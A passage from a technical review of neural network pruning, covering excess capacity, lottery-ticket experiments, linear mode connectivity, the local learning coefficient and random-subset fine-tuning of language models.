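| OPT-125M | 0% | 125 million | 27.60 |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.5% | 124 million | 25.23 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0% | 500 million | 12.87 |
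| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 495 million | 12.03 |

The pruned models' loss is lower than the small dense models' by 0.09 nats in the OPT pair and 0.07 in the Qwen pair. Jang and colleagues call the margin narrow, and some of it may come from extra training that only the pruned models received.

Frantar and Alistarh measured a perplexity of 14.62 for the dense OPT-1.3B. Its loss is about 0.64 nats lower than that of OPT-125M, which has a tenth as many weights. When OPT-1.3B was pruned to the smaller size, only 0.09 nats of this advantage remained, or about a seventh. Most of its weights were therefore not excess capacity in the strict sense, because a model with a tenth as many weights would not have done as well.

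Comparing models by their number of weights also favors sparse models, because a sparse model has to store the positions of its weights as well as their values. If a fraction p of the weights is kept, storing their positions takes at least −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits per original weight. At 99% sparsity, this is 0.081 bits per original weight, or about 8 bits per remaining weight. The positions can encode part of what the model has learned. A sparse model and a dense model with the same number of weights therefore don't have equal capacity, so a small advantage for the sparse one is unsurprising.

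A small network that matches the dense one is strong evidence of excess capacity, but only for the loss or accuracy that the researchers measured. This test has given clear examples in image classifiers, but the available comparisons suggest that small language models perform much worse than the dense ones.

### Widening a network on a fixed task

If a task needs a certain number of units and researchers widen the network, all the additional units should be surplus. *Frivolous Units* tested this on image classifiers and small fully connected networks, most of them at five widths from a quarter to four times the standard size. The two widest versions of the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 needed more hardware than the researchers had, so they varied the size of just one of its layers over that range instead. The study distinguished two kinds of surplus:

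- Prunable units are ones that the network can lose with little change to its output. The researchers switched off random sets of units and found the largest fraction that changed at most 20% of the labels the network gave to test examples.
- Redundant units are ones whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of others. The researchers counted how many combinations of units they needed to reproduce 95% of the variation in a layer's activity, and took the remainder as redundant.

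Units can be prunable without being redundant, for instance if the output layer doesn't use them, and redundant units aren't always prunable. Suppose two identical units with output u have outgoing weights of 10.5 and −9.5, so the next layer receives 10.5u − 9.5u = u. A single unit with an outgoing weight of 1 could replace both, but deleting either one changes the next layer's input to −9.5u or 10.5u.

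For each network, the researchers calculated a gain, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grew when the width doubled. A gain above 2 means that the number of these units grows faster than the width. The gain was above 2 in every case except redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels.

A gain slightly above 2 is far from what pure excess capacity predicts. Suppose a layer has 400 units, of which 100 are prunable. If the width doubles and the task needs no more units than before, 500 of the 800 units should be prunable, a gain of 5. With a gain of 2.2, only 220 are prunable, and the number that aren't rises from 300 to 580. *Frivolous Units* found that the number of units that aren't prunable also increased, though more slowly than the size of the network. Its measure may exaggerate the number of units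 in use, because the researchers deleted units at random and could probably have deleted more by choosing them carefully.

The form of the excess capacity depends on how the weights are initialized. Two sets of AlexNet networks differed only in the spread of their random starting weights. In one set, wider networks tolerated random deletion of units much better. In the other, tolerance grew much less with width, but the units became more correlated with one another. Both sets kept their accuracy at every width. A test that only deletes units could therefore find a lot of excess capacity in one set and little in the other, although both had learned the task equally well.

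Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, ran a similar test on individual weights over a wider range of sizes, with the largest model 50 times as wide as the smallest. They could prune a large proportion of the weights without hurting performance, but that proportion barely changed with width. Making a fully connected network 50 times as wide multiplies the number of weights between hidden layers by 2,500. If the prunable proportion stays the same, the number of weights that must be kept also grows 2,500-fold, although the task is no harder.

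Other experiments found that the prunable proportion rises with width. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023) describes a 2021 result of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measured the smallest fraction of weights that a network could keep without its training loss rising. This fraction correctly predicted that larger models do better on new data, so a greater share of their weights must have been prunable. The disagreement may come from differences in architecture, pruning procedure or tolerance.

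A method that doesn't delete weights gives a result much closer to what excess capacity predicts. Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks whose weights could move only within a small random slice of the space of all possible weights. They increased the number of dimensions of the slice until the network reached about 90% of normal performance. The number needed varied little across models of vastly different sizes. This is evidence that the task's requirements are nearly fixed, at least for 90% of normal performance, although the number of weights that survive pruning grows with model size.

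The two results are compatible if training spreads a function over whatever weights are available, as it seems to have done in the toy networks of Matveev and colleagues. A constant number of surviving weights would have been strong evidence of excess capacity. A growing number shows that the trained network uses the additional weights, but not that the task requires them.

### Making the data more demanding

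If weights are removable because the task is too easy for the network, harder data should make fewer of them removable. One way to vary the difficulty is to vary the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to tell the examples apart. Photographs of a chair on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle changes, one number identifies each photograph. Many researchers believe the manifold hypothesis, which says that real images, text and sound also have an intrinsic dimension much lower than their raw size.

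*The Effect of Data Dimensionality on Neural Network Prunability* (2022) studied whether this low-dimensional structure affects how much of a network one can prune. Earlier work gave reason to expect an effect, because it had indicated that intrinsic dimension may influence how many examples a network needs to learn a task.

*Revisiting hard thresholding for DNN pruning* (2019) reports the clearest test. It used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of inputs that vary most, to limit the data to at most k dimensions. It then trained a separate classifier for each k and deleted the smallest weights, up to 95% of them. Accuracy fell much further with k = 350 than with k = 50. *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* describes another experiment, which used artificially generated images of known intrinsic dimension and also found that intrinsic dimension correlates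 with prunability.

These results fit the excess-capacity explanation, but smaller margins could also explain them. A classifier's margin is the distance between an example and the point at which the classifier would change its answer. If harder data lead to smaller margins, the same disturbance to the weights will change more answers, even if the network has just as many spare weights. *Revisiting hard thresholding for DNN pruning* includes both the margin and the dimension in its theory, and notes that the margin varies between trained networks. Retraining after pruning could separate the two causes, since a network with spare capacity should recover.

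Random labels seem to demand more of a network, because it can't use any general rule and has to memorize every example. In *Frivolous Units*, AlexNet and ResNet-56 networks of standard size or larger memorized at least 99% of randomly labelled CIFAR-10 training images. The number of surplus units still grew with width, although in ResNet-56 the number of prunable units no longer grew faster than the network. So a network can have surplus units without having found a simple general rule.

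Random labels may not use up a network's capacity, because they contain few bits compared with its weights. A random choice among ten labels carries log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the labels for the 50,000 training images carry about 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights could store them all at a sixth of a bit per weight. Computers usually store each weight with 16 or 32 bits, though the network may not be able to use all of those bits for memory. How much data fills a network therefore depends partly on how many bits each weight needs to hold.

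### Bits per weight and the local learning coefficient

Urdshals and colleagues used the shape of the loss around the trained weights to estimate how many bits each weight needs. They drew on singular learning theory, which applies when many different settings of the weights give the same function. Let K(w) be the loss at weights w minus the loss at the trained weights, and let V(ε) be the volume of the region near the trained weights where K(w) is at most ε. When this region is large, the weights can change more without raising the loss much, so we can describe them less precisely.

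As ε gets smaller, the region shrinks at a rate that depends mainly on an exponent λ:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and m is a whole number that matters much less than λ. Each example below has two weights, and the last column gives the effect of dividing ε by 16.

| Excess loss | Region where it is at most ε | λ | Effect on volume |
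|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc with area πε | 1 | Shrinks 16-fold |
| w₁² | A strip with width 2√ε | 1/2 | Shrinks 4-fold |
| w₁⁴ | A strip with width 2·ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | Shrinks 2-fold |

In the first example, both weights matter and λ is half the number of weights, its usual value for simple statistical models. In the second, w₂ has no effect and λ is half as large as in the first. In the third, w₂ again has no effect, but the loss is so flat near w₁ = 0 that λ is smaller still. The LLC therefore reflects this partial slack as well as weights that do nothing.

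#### From volume to message length

To connect λ with information, Urdshals and colleagues considered the shortest message that would convey n examples to someone who already has the untrained network:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of weight settings such that every function the network can compute is within ε of one on the list.
2. The sender names one setting. Its name has length log(total volume / V(ε)), so functions that take up more of the space of weights have shorter names.
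3. The sender transmits the examples in a code based on the named setting's predictions. Better predictions make this part shorter.

A finer list gives better predictions but longer names. The best balance is at ε proportional to 1/n, because n examples can't distinguish functions that are much closer together than that. The volume V(ε) is then roughly proportional to n^(−λ), and the name's length grows as λ log n. The full result is

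R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where R is the extra length of the message compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data.

For example, suppose a network has 1,000 weights and n is one million, so log₂n is about 20. If λ has its usual value of 500, the leading term is about 10,000 bits, or 10 bits per weight. If λ is 50, it is about 1,000 bits, or one bit per weight. The network has the same number of weights in both cases, but the second function takes a tenth as much information to specify.

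The theorem assumes that the examples are independent of one another and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which isn't realistic for language models. Urdshals and colleagues used a less formal argument for practical compression. If we round each of d weights to a grid with spacing h, each grid cell has volume of about h^d. Requiring the cell to be no larger than the low-loss region gives the number of bits needed per weight:

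b ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

A cell can have a smaller volume than the region and still not fit inside it, for instance if the region is long and thin. Ordinary rounding may then need more bits than the formula predicts.

#### The Pythia experiments

Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with the compressibility of the Pythia models at training steps from 2,000 to 90,000. They set ε at 0.5 nats, near the point where the loss began to rise steeply. For quantization, they measured the fewest levels to which they could round the weights without raising the loss by more than ε. Models with a larger estimated λ needed more levels. Within each model, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit) after they excluded some training steps.

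This is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks from the R². The formula predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels rises linearly with λ, but Urdshals and colleagues describe the number itself as rising linearly. The two are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. In most of the models, λ also rose smoothly during training, so any other quantity that changed steadily would correlate with it. Plotting compressibility against the training step gave similar curves.

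The estimates of λ are uncertain too. Calculating λ exactly isn't feasible for a large transformer, so Urdshals and colleagues let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a force pulling them back, and measured how much the loss rose on average. They caution that the result depends on the procedure's settings and may be systematically biased. Both this procedure and quantization involve disturbing all the weights a little and measuring the effect on the loss, so we should expect some agreement between them even if the theory is wrong.

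They tested other kinds of compression as well:

| Compression | Relationship with estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Quantization | Larger λ, less compressible; nearly linear over much of training |
| Factorization | Mostly the same, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly the same |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | No simple pattern |
| Deleting random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Not compared, because the loss curves were too rugged |

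The only pruning tested was the random deletion of heads, so the experiments show that a model's weights need more precision as training goes on, but not that fewer of them can be removed.

λ and prunability may also differ for a mathematical reason. Suppose a network's output depends on two weights only through their product, as it can when they are in successive layers, and the excess loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is equally good, so λ is 1/2, the same as if w₂ had no effect. But deleting either weight would make the product 0 and raise the loss by 1, so pruning can't remove the spare half of the capacity. Rounding can use this spare capacity because it only needs a nearby point in the low-loss region, while pruning needs the region to extend to a point where some weights are exactly zero. A small λ relative to the number of weights is therefore evidence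 of excess capacity even in a network that is hard to prune, although it doesn't guarantee that anyone could have trained a smaller network to do the same job.

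## Testing whether removable weights are a by-product of training

Pruning a large network sometimes works better than training a small one from scratch, as the by-product explanation predicts. Frankle and Carbin tested the lottery-ticket version of that explanation, in which the large network's advantage comes from favourable random starting weights.

### The lottery-ticket experiment

Their procedure checks whether the weights that survive pruning could have learned the task without the others:

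1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the surviving weights, smallest magnitude first. This gives a mask.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the resulting subnetwork alone, with the mask fixed.

The subnetwork is a winning ticket if it reaches the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the dense network needed. Frankle and Carbin usually repeated steps 2 to 4 in rounds, deleting 20% of the surviving weights each time. About 51% of the weights remain after three rounds, 21% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen.

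"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports winning tickets in the digit network with 266,200 weights and in three small image networks, Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, the table gives the size of the ticket that learned fastest and the size of the most accurate one. Learning speed is based on the number of training steps a ticket took to reach its lowest loss on held-out data, compared with the dense network.

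| Network | Weights | Fastest ticket | Most accurate ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 266,200 | 21% kept, 1.6 times as fast | 13.5% kept, +0.3 points |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 8.8% kept, 3.5 times as fast | 4.6% kept, +3.4 points |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 9.2% kept, 3.5 times as fast | 11.1% kept, +3.5 points |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 15.1% kept, 2.5 times as fast | 26.4% kept, +3.3 points |

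To test whether any small network might have done as well, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but gave the surviving weights new random values. In the digit network, these reinitialized subnetworks fell below the full network's accuracy once they had only 21.1% of the weights (about 56,000), whereas the tickets didn't fall below it until 2.9% (about 7,700). With its original starting values, the network could therefore be about seven times smaller before losing accuracy. In Conv-2 and Conv-4, lightly pruned subnetworks matched or slightly exceeded the full network's accuracy even when reinitialized, so the mask has some value of its own.

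Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights did. This is evidence against the explanation that winning tickets learn well because their weights start close to their final values. The starting values seem to make learning easier without containing the solution.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that ordinary training finds a well-initialized subset of the weights and mostly trains that subset. A larger network would then be easier to train because it contains more possible subsets. If so, the removable weights would be a by-product of training, but Frankle and Carbin did not test this. A winning ticket is a subset that could have learned the task alone, but the other weights may still have helped when the dense network learned it.

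### Larger networks and early checkpoints

The experiment failed on larger networks with standard training settings. On VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, subnetworks trained at the usual learning rate of 0.1 did no better with their original starting weights than with new random ones. Frankle and Carbin found tickets with as few as 1.5% of the weights when they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps. On a small residual network, ResNet-20, they found tickets only at lower learning rates.

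Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, connected these failures to the randomness of training. Training takes its examples in random order and often crops or flips images at random, so two runs from the same starting weights end with different weights. To measure how much the randomness matters, they used the following test:

1. Train a network for k steps and make two copies.
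2. Finish training each copy with a different random order of examples.
3. Average the final weights W₁ and W₂ in different proportions, giving networks with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ for α between 0 and 1.
4. Find the highest error among these averages, and subtract the mean error of the two trained copies.

The result is the error barrier. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero, meaning that every network on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as they do. Frankle and colleagues counted a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero. If two CIFAR-10 networks each have an error of 8% and the network made by averaging their weights has an error of 90%, which is chance level, the barrier is 82 points.

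The digit network's two copies were linearly connected even when they separated at step 0. In the larger networks, averages of copies that separated at step 0 did no better than random guessing. But copies that separated after 3% of training for ResNet-20, or 20% for ResNet-50, were linearly connected whatever the order of the examples. Early training therefore determines which region of good solutions the network will reach.

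The pruned subnetworks followed the same pattern. The table shows test accuracy, in percent, with the surviving weights reset to their values at step 0. The last two columns are controls.

| Network | Dense | Original starting weights | Same mask, new random weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
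| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 73.1 |

Only the digit subnetwork matched its dense network, and only its copies were linearly connected. In ResNet-20, neither the mask nor the starting weights gave any advantage. When the researchers lowered the learning rate or raised it gradually, as Frankle and Carbin had done to find tickets, subnetworks again matched their dense networks and their copies were again linearly connected.

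Rewinding the surviving weights to an early checkpoint instead of to step 0 solved the problem for the larger networks. Subnetworks of ResNet-20 became both stable and as accurate as the dense network when rewound to step 500, 0.8% of the way through training. The checkpoint had to be 1.6% of the way through training for VGG-16 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. Subnetworks with random masks or new random weights did not match the dense networks from any checkpoint tested.

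Rewound weights are no longer random, because the dense network has trained them for hundreds or thousands of steps, so Frankle and colleagues stopped calling the subnetworks that start from them winning tickets. The evidence from larger networks favours a broader by-product explanation over one that depends on lucky starting values. In the broader explanation, the extra weights help the network through an early stage of training.

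#### How much random pruning can remove

Some weights can be removed without any of this information. Frankle and colleagues also tested how many weights they could remove at random, with rewinding allowed, while losing less than 0.2 points of accuracy relative to the dense network. ResNet-20 could lose 20% of its weights at random, compared with 86.6% when repeated pruning chose the weights to remove. For VGG-16, the figures were 83.2% and 98.8%.

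At 50% sparsity, the ResNet-20 result is informative about the choice of weights, whereas the VGG-16 result mostly reflects excess capacity. The random-mask result depends on the pruning procedure, though. When the same researchers later pruned VGG-16 before any training, random masks gave full accuracy only up to 20% sparsity.

### Masks made before training

If a good mask only selected lucky starting weights, we should be able to find one by inspecting the network before training. Several methods try to do this, including SNIP, which scores each weight by its size times the slope of the loss and removes the lowest-scoring weights before the first training step.

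In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested SNIP, the similar methods GraSP and SynFlow, and magnitude pruning of the random starting weights. All four usually beat random pruning but did worse than magnitude pruning after training. On VGG-16, SNIP and SynFlow kept full accuracy up to 59% sparsity, compared with 93.1% for magnitude pruning after training. On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the four methods kept full accuracy at higher sparsity than random pruning did.

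They then ran two controls. Shuffling a mask moves its zeros to random places in the same layer, so each layer keeps the same number of weights. Reinitializing keeps the mask and draws new starting weights. Neither change lowered accuracy for any of the early methods, and shuffling sometimes raised it. With masks from pruning after training, either change lowered accuracy.

The early methods were therefore useful only for setting how many weights each layer should keep, not for choosing individual weights. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, found that the controls hardly changed the distribution of surviving weights in each layer, which helps explain why the controls did no harm. This also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the layer sizes produced by pruning are useful even with new random weights.

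When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning after some training, the resulting subnetworks were more accurate, and both controls began to reduce their accuracy. But the methods had to be applied nearly halfway through training to match the dense network's accuracy, if they matched it at all. Information about which individual weights to keep seems to develop during training, although a better method might find it earlier.

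Newer methods do find useful masks early. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) froze ResNet-20's weights after 3,000 training steps, about 7.5 passes through CIFAR-10. They then learned the whole mask together instead of scoring each weight separately, choosing the mask that kept the network's outputs closest to the dense network's. With 1.44% of weights left, their subnetworks passed both controls and reached 80.26% accuracy, compared with 80.90% for repeated pruning with rewinding and 67.73% for SNIP. Their method took 320 passes through the data, compared with 3,058 for repeated pruning.

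This suggests that much of the information in a good mask is available soon after training begins, and that weights must be chosen as a group. But 80% accuracy is more than 10 points below the dense ResNet-20's, so none of these subnetworks is a winning ticket.

#### The 2021 sanity checks

How well the dense network is trained also affects whether a ticket exists. If the dense network is trained badly, a subnetwork can match it easily. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, therefore required a ticket to do four things at a sparsity high enough to be useful:

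- match the best dense network, trained with the best learning rate for enough steps (within 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet);
- match the dense network trained at the same learning rate as the ticket;
- clearly beat the same mask with new random weights, whatever learning rate the latter uses;
- clearly beat a narrower dense network with the same number of weights.

The researchers found no clear case that met all of these requirements across several residual networks, VGG-16 and MobileNet, a small network. Some subnetworks met all but the first requirement, and they called these "secondary prize" tickets.

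Training the dense ResNet-20 longer widened its lead over the ticket at 91.4% sparsity from 0.9 to 2.2 points. With a learning rate of 0.005 and 78 passes through the data, the dense network reached 88.0% accuracy, the ticket 87.1% and the reinitialized subnetwork 80.3%. With 160 passes, the figures were 89.6%, 87.4% and 82.9%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the dense network reached 92.3%, and no subnetwork at this sparsity came close.

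The ticket test failed on VGG-16 for a different reason. At the same sparsity, the ticket and the reinitialized subnetwork both matched the best dense network, so the ticket had no advantage. Most of VGG-16's weights were unnecessary for CIFAR-10. A failed ticket test can therefore mean either that the subnetwork needed more from the dense network than its initial weights, or that it didn't need those weights.

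These sanity checks are strong evidence against the claim that sparse subnetworks could usually have been trained from their initial random weights. They provide much less evidence about rewinding, which Ma and colleagues treat as a separate technique.

### Whether a ticket leads back to a solution already found

A mask from the end of training may help because it guides the subnetwork back to the solution that the dense network found. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared three networks with the same mask: one pruned during training, a ticket that starts from the dense network's early weights, and one that starts from new random weights. They did this for a digit network with 95% of its weights removed and for ResNet-50 with 80% removed. The ResNet-50 ticket started from the dense network's weights at step 2,000.

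For ResNet-50, the trained ticket was a distance of 39 from the pruned network, measured between their lists of weights, while the randomly started network was 216 away. An error barrier separated the pruned network from the randomly started network, but not from the ticket.

The ticket's predictions were also similar to the pruned network's. The table shows how often five networks of each kind chose a different label from the pruned network on ImageNet, and how much combining the five networks' predictions raised accuracy. Combining predictions helps most when networks make different mistakes.

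| Five sparse ResNet-50s | Average accuracy | Disagreement with the pruned network | Gain from combining five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.73% | 9.4% | 0.54 points |
| New random weights, same mask | 71.16% | 20.3% | 2.89 points |
| Pruned from five different random starts | 75.65% | 16.2% | 2.15 points |

The tickets mostly relearned the pruned solution. Evci and colleagues concluded that tickets may succeed more because of the pruning method that produced the mask than because of any special quality of their starting weights. This weakens the interpretation of a ticket as an independent small network that the dense network happened to contain, because finding the mask required training the dense network first.

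However, this doesn't show that a network has to be dense to find a good solution. Evci and colleagues also tested methods that keep a network sparse throughout training but change its mask along the way. The most successful, RigL, regularly drops the smallest weights and adds connections where the slope of the loss is largest. At 80% sparsity, it reached 74.4% accuracy with ResNet-50, compared with about 70.7% for a fixed mask with new random weights and 76.75% for the dense network. With five times as many training steps, RigL can match dense networks. The extra weights seem to provide a choice of connections to try, which a sparse network can also get by changing its connections over a longer run.

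#### From one sparsity to the next

Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, followed the solutions through successive rounds of pruning. The possible settings of the weights form a space with one dimension per weight. A pruning mask restricts the network to a flat slice of that space in which the deleted weights are zero. Retraining can succeed only if this slice passes through the region of good solutions.

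"Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" reports that when a round of pruning produced a subnetwork as accurate as the dense one, its solution was linearly connected to the previous round's solution, meaning that error did not rise along the straight line between them. When accuracy fell, the two solutions were not linearly connected. The mask therefore identifies a slice of weight space that still meets the low-error region around the previous solution. Training from rewound weights returns to that region if the weights come from a late enough checkpoint that small changes to them don't lead training to a different region. For ResNet-50, a checkpoint at step 5,000 worked but one at step 1,250 did not.

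After many rounds, the final solution can be far from the first one. In ResNet-50, an error barrier separated the earliest accurate solution from the sparsest accurate one, even though each solution was connected to the next. A ticket thus leads back to the solution one round earlier, but not necessarily to the dense network's solution.

Paul and colleagues also explained why one large deletion works less well than several small ones. Suppose the loss is quadratic near a solution with D weights, and let rᵢ be how far one can move in direction i before the error becomes too large. Steep directions have a small rᵢ and flat ones have a large rᵢ. If a deletion moves the weights a distance R, a random slice will probably still meet the good region as long as the fraction deleted is below

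f = (1/D)·Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²)

A direction that is flat compared with R, meaning rᵢ is much larger than R, adds almost 1 to the sum, and a steep one adds almost nothing. Suppose there are 100 weights, with 30 flat directions where rᵢ = 3R and 70 steep ones where rᵢ = R/3. The sum is 30 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.1 = 34, so one step can remove about 34% of the weights. The formula predicted the limit for random pruning well. Magnitude pruning could exceed it slightly because the smallest weights tend to lie in flat directions, as Le Cun and colleagues' method requires. As the network gets sparser, fewer flat directions remain, so each round can delete less.

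Few small weights remain after a round of pruning, but retraining from an early checkpoint, or with the full learning-rate schedule, creates many more. Retraining at a low final learning rate doesn't create many, and it fails at lower sparsities. So the weights deleted in the tenth round may have been large and useful in the first.

### Solutions in an untrained network

A stronger form of the hypothesis is that a random network already contains a subnetwork that performs the task without training. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that raised an untrained network's accuracy to 86% on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. They also found that reinitialized subnetworks train well if each weight keeps its original sign.

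Applying a mask to a random network has a similar effect to training. If training the dense network moved a weight close to zero, setting that weight to zero in the random network moves it most of the way to its trained value. The masks therefore contain information from the training data, and an accuracy of 86% after masking doesn't mean that the random network already recognised digits.

#### The theorem and its width requirement

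Malach and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with twice the depth contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that approximates the target as closely as desired. Choosing the mask is enough, without training any weights. For a target of width d and depth l, their proof requires a random network about d⁴l² times as wide as the target, ignoring constants. For a width of 100 and a depth of 3, that is about 900 million times as wide.

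The requirement is so large because the construction needs, for each target weight, a random weight that is already close to it. Suppose we want a weight of 0.30 to within 0.01 and draw random numbers uniformly between −1 and 1. Each draw has a 1% chance of being close enough, so we need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of success.

Matching a target weight such as 0.30 takes far fewer random weights if several can be added together. Ten random weights have 1,023 non-empty subsets, and fifteen have 32,767, so some subset will probably add up to almost exactly 0.30. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) cites a proof based on this idea, in which the random network has to be wider than the target network only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size.

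The theorem describes what a random network contains, and gives no reason to think gradient descent finds it. Choosing the mask is also a form of learning, because the positions of the surviving weights can encode information about the task. The random network also has to be larger than the target, so a network of ordinary size could contain good approximations only of smaller networks, which may not be good enough for the task.

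#### The looser picture and the tangent space

People on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI safety, have described the hypothesis more loosely. They say a random network starts with a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and training strengthens that subnetwork while weakening the others. This claims more than Frankle and Carbin did, because their tickets had to train before they could do the task. It is also hard to reconcile with their finding that ticket weights move more than others, and with the failure of step-0 tickets in larger networks.

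John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2021 post on the forum that present-day networks are too small to contain something like a dog recogniser by chance. He suggested that the lottery is over small changes to the weights, and that the random network's tangent space, instead of the network itself, contains a solution. For a small change Δ in the starting weights w₀, the output is approximately

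f(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Δ·∇f(x; w₀)

where ∇f holds the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The tangent space is the set of functions that the right-hand side can produce as Δ varies. Fitting n training examples means solving n linear equations, one per example, with as many unknowns as there are weights. If there are more weights than examples, there are usually many solutions, and training only has to find one.

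This explains why extra weights make training easy, but it doesn't imply that the network can do without them afterwards. The solution usually changes every weight a little, and the final network still depends on the starting values. Deleting a weight removes its starting value as well as the change, which could disturb the network much more than training did.

The error barriers are also evidence against applying this picture to larger networks from step 0. If the approximation held throughout training, averaging two networks' weights would average their outputs. The averaged network would then correctly classify every image that both networks classified correctly, so averaging two accurate networks could not produce one that performs at chance. Frankle and colleagues found that it did when copies of their larger networks separated at step 0. Wentworth's version may still describe training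 after the network has become stable.

### What a ticket preserves in a toy network

It is hard to tell what a ticket preserves in an ordinary network because nobody knows what most of the network's weights compute. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) used networks small enough to inspect. Each network takes true-or-false inputs, which are arranged in groups of four, and must answer "true" if all four inputs in at least one group are true. Most of their examples have 16 or 32 hidden neurons and 8 or 16 groups.

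The network first mixes its inputs using a fixed or learned table of weights, so the next layer's weights look meaningless. Multiplying the two sets of weights recovers how much each neuron responds to each original input. After training, some neurons respond positively to all four inputs of a group, which adds evidence for "true". Others respond positively to one and negatively to three, which adds evidence against it. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes.

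In one run, they kept the largest 25% of the main layer's weights and measured accuracy at each stage:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dense network after training | 97.8% |
| The same network, masked, with trained weights | 72.5% |
| Starting weights, masked, before retraining | 85.6% |
| Starting weights, masked, after retraining | 96.3% |

Surprisingly, the masked starting weights did better than the masked trained weights. Each entry in the response table is a sum over many weights, so removing some weights changes every sum. In this run, deleting three-quarters of the random weights created new codes. Training then completed other patterns that were already close to codes and dropped some that were crowded into the same neuron.

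The retrained subnetwork often placed a code in a different neuron than the dense network did. One code, for instance, moved from a crowded neuron to a less crowded one. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a set of possible places for the codes and enough flexibility for training to arrange them without interference, but not the particular job of each neuron.

This result supports a limited version of the lottery idea, because some of the useful structure started close to the solution. It also shows that a ticket can match the dense network's accuracy with a different internal arrangement. Evci and colleagues found that tickets in image networks relearned much the same function as the pruned network, which is compatible with this result because different arrangements can compute the same function. However, the toy task has a known set of correct codes, and Bebchuk and Shavit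 do not claim that the same account holds for large networks.

### Random subsets of a pretrained model

*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) seems at first to show that almost any small subset of a language model's weights is a winning ticket. Its experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

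Training only a random 1% of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters usually gave results as good as or better than training all the weights. Nearly all of 20 different random choices worked on each of three tests, two with mathematics problems and one that involved sorting names. Any two choices had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common, as expected by chance.

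The other 99% of the weights were frozen at their pretrained values, and the model used all of them in every forward pass. None of the twenty "tickets" was a subnetwork that works with the other weights set to zero. The experiment therefore shows how few weights have to change during this kind of training, but it gives no evidence about how many could be removed.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the pretrained model only slightly. Adewuyi and colleagues estimated that the slopes computed during training on the name-sorting task lay mostly in about 44 directions, out of a possible 490 million. If each direction changes many weights slightly, a random set of a few million weights can reproduce almost any necessary change. Results got much worse when training could change fewer than about 0.01% of the weights, or roughly 49,000 in the smaller model.

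Wentworth's tangent-space picture is more plausible here than for a network that starts from random weights, because the model is already good and the changes are small. But it may still not hold, since training only 1% of the weights used a learning rate 100 times higher than training all of them, and runs with masks collapsed more often than full training runs.

### Heavy-tailed weights

Training may also make weights removable even if those weights did not help the network learn. Barsbey and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the noise in gradient descent can give the weights a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few are much larger than the rest, so that deleting the small ones changes little.

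To see how noise can do this, consider one weight w whose loss is quadratic. The step size is η, and each batch of examples gives a slightly different estimate of the curvature h and of the slope at zero, −b. One training step then gives

w ← (1 − ηh)·w + ηb

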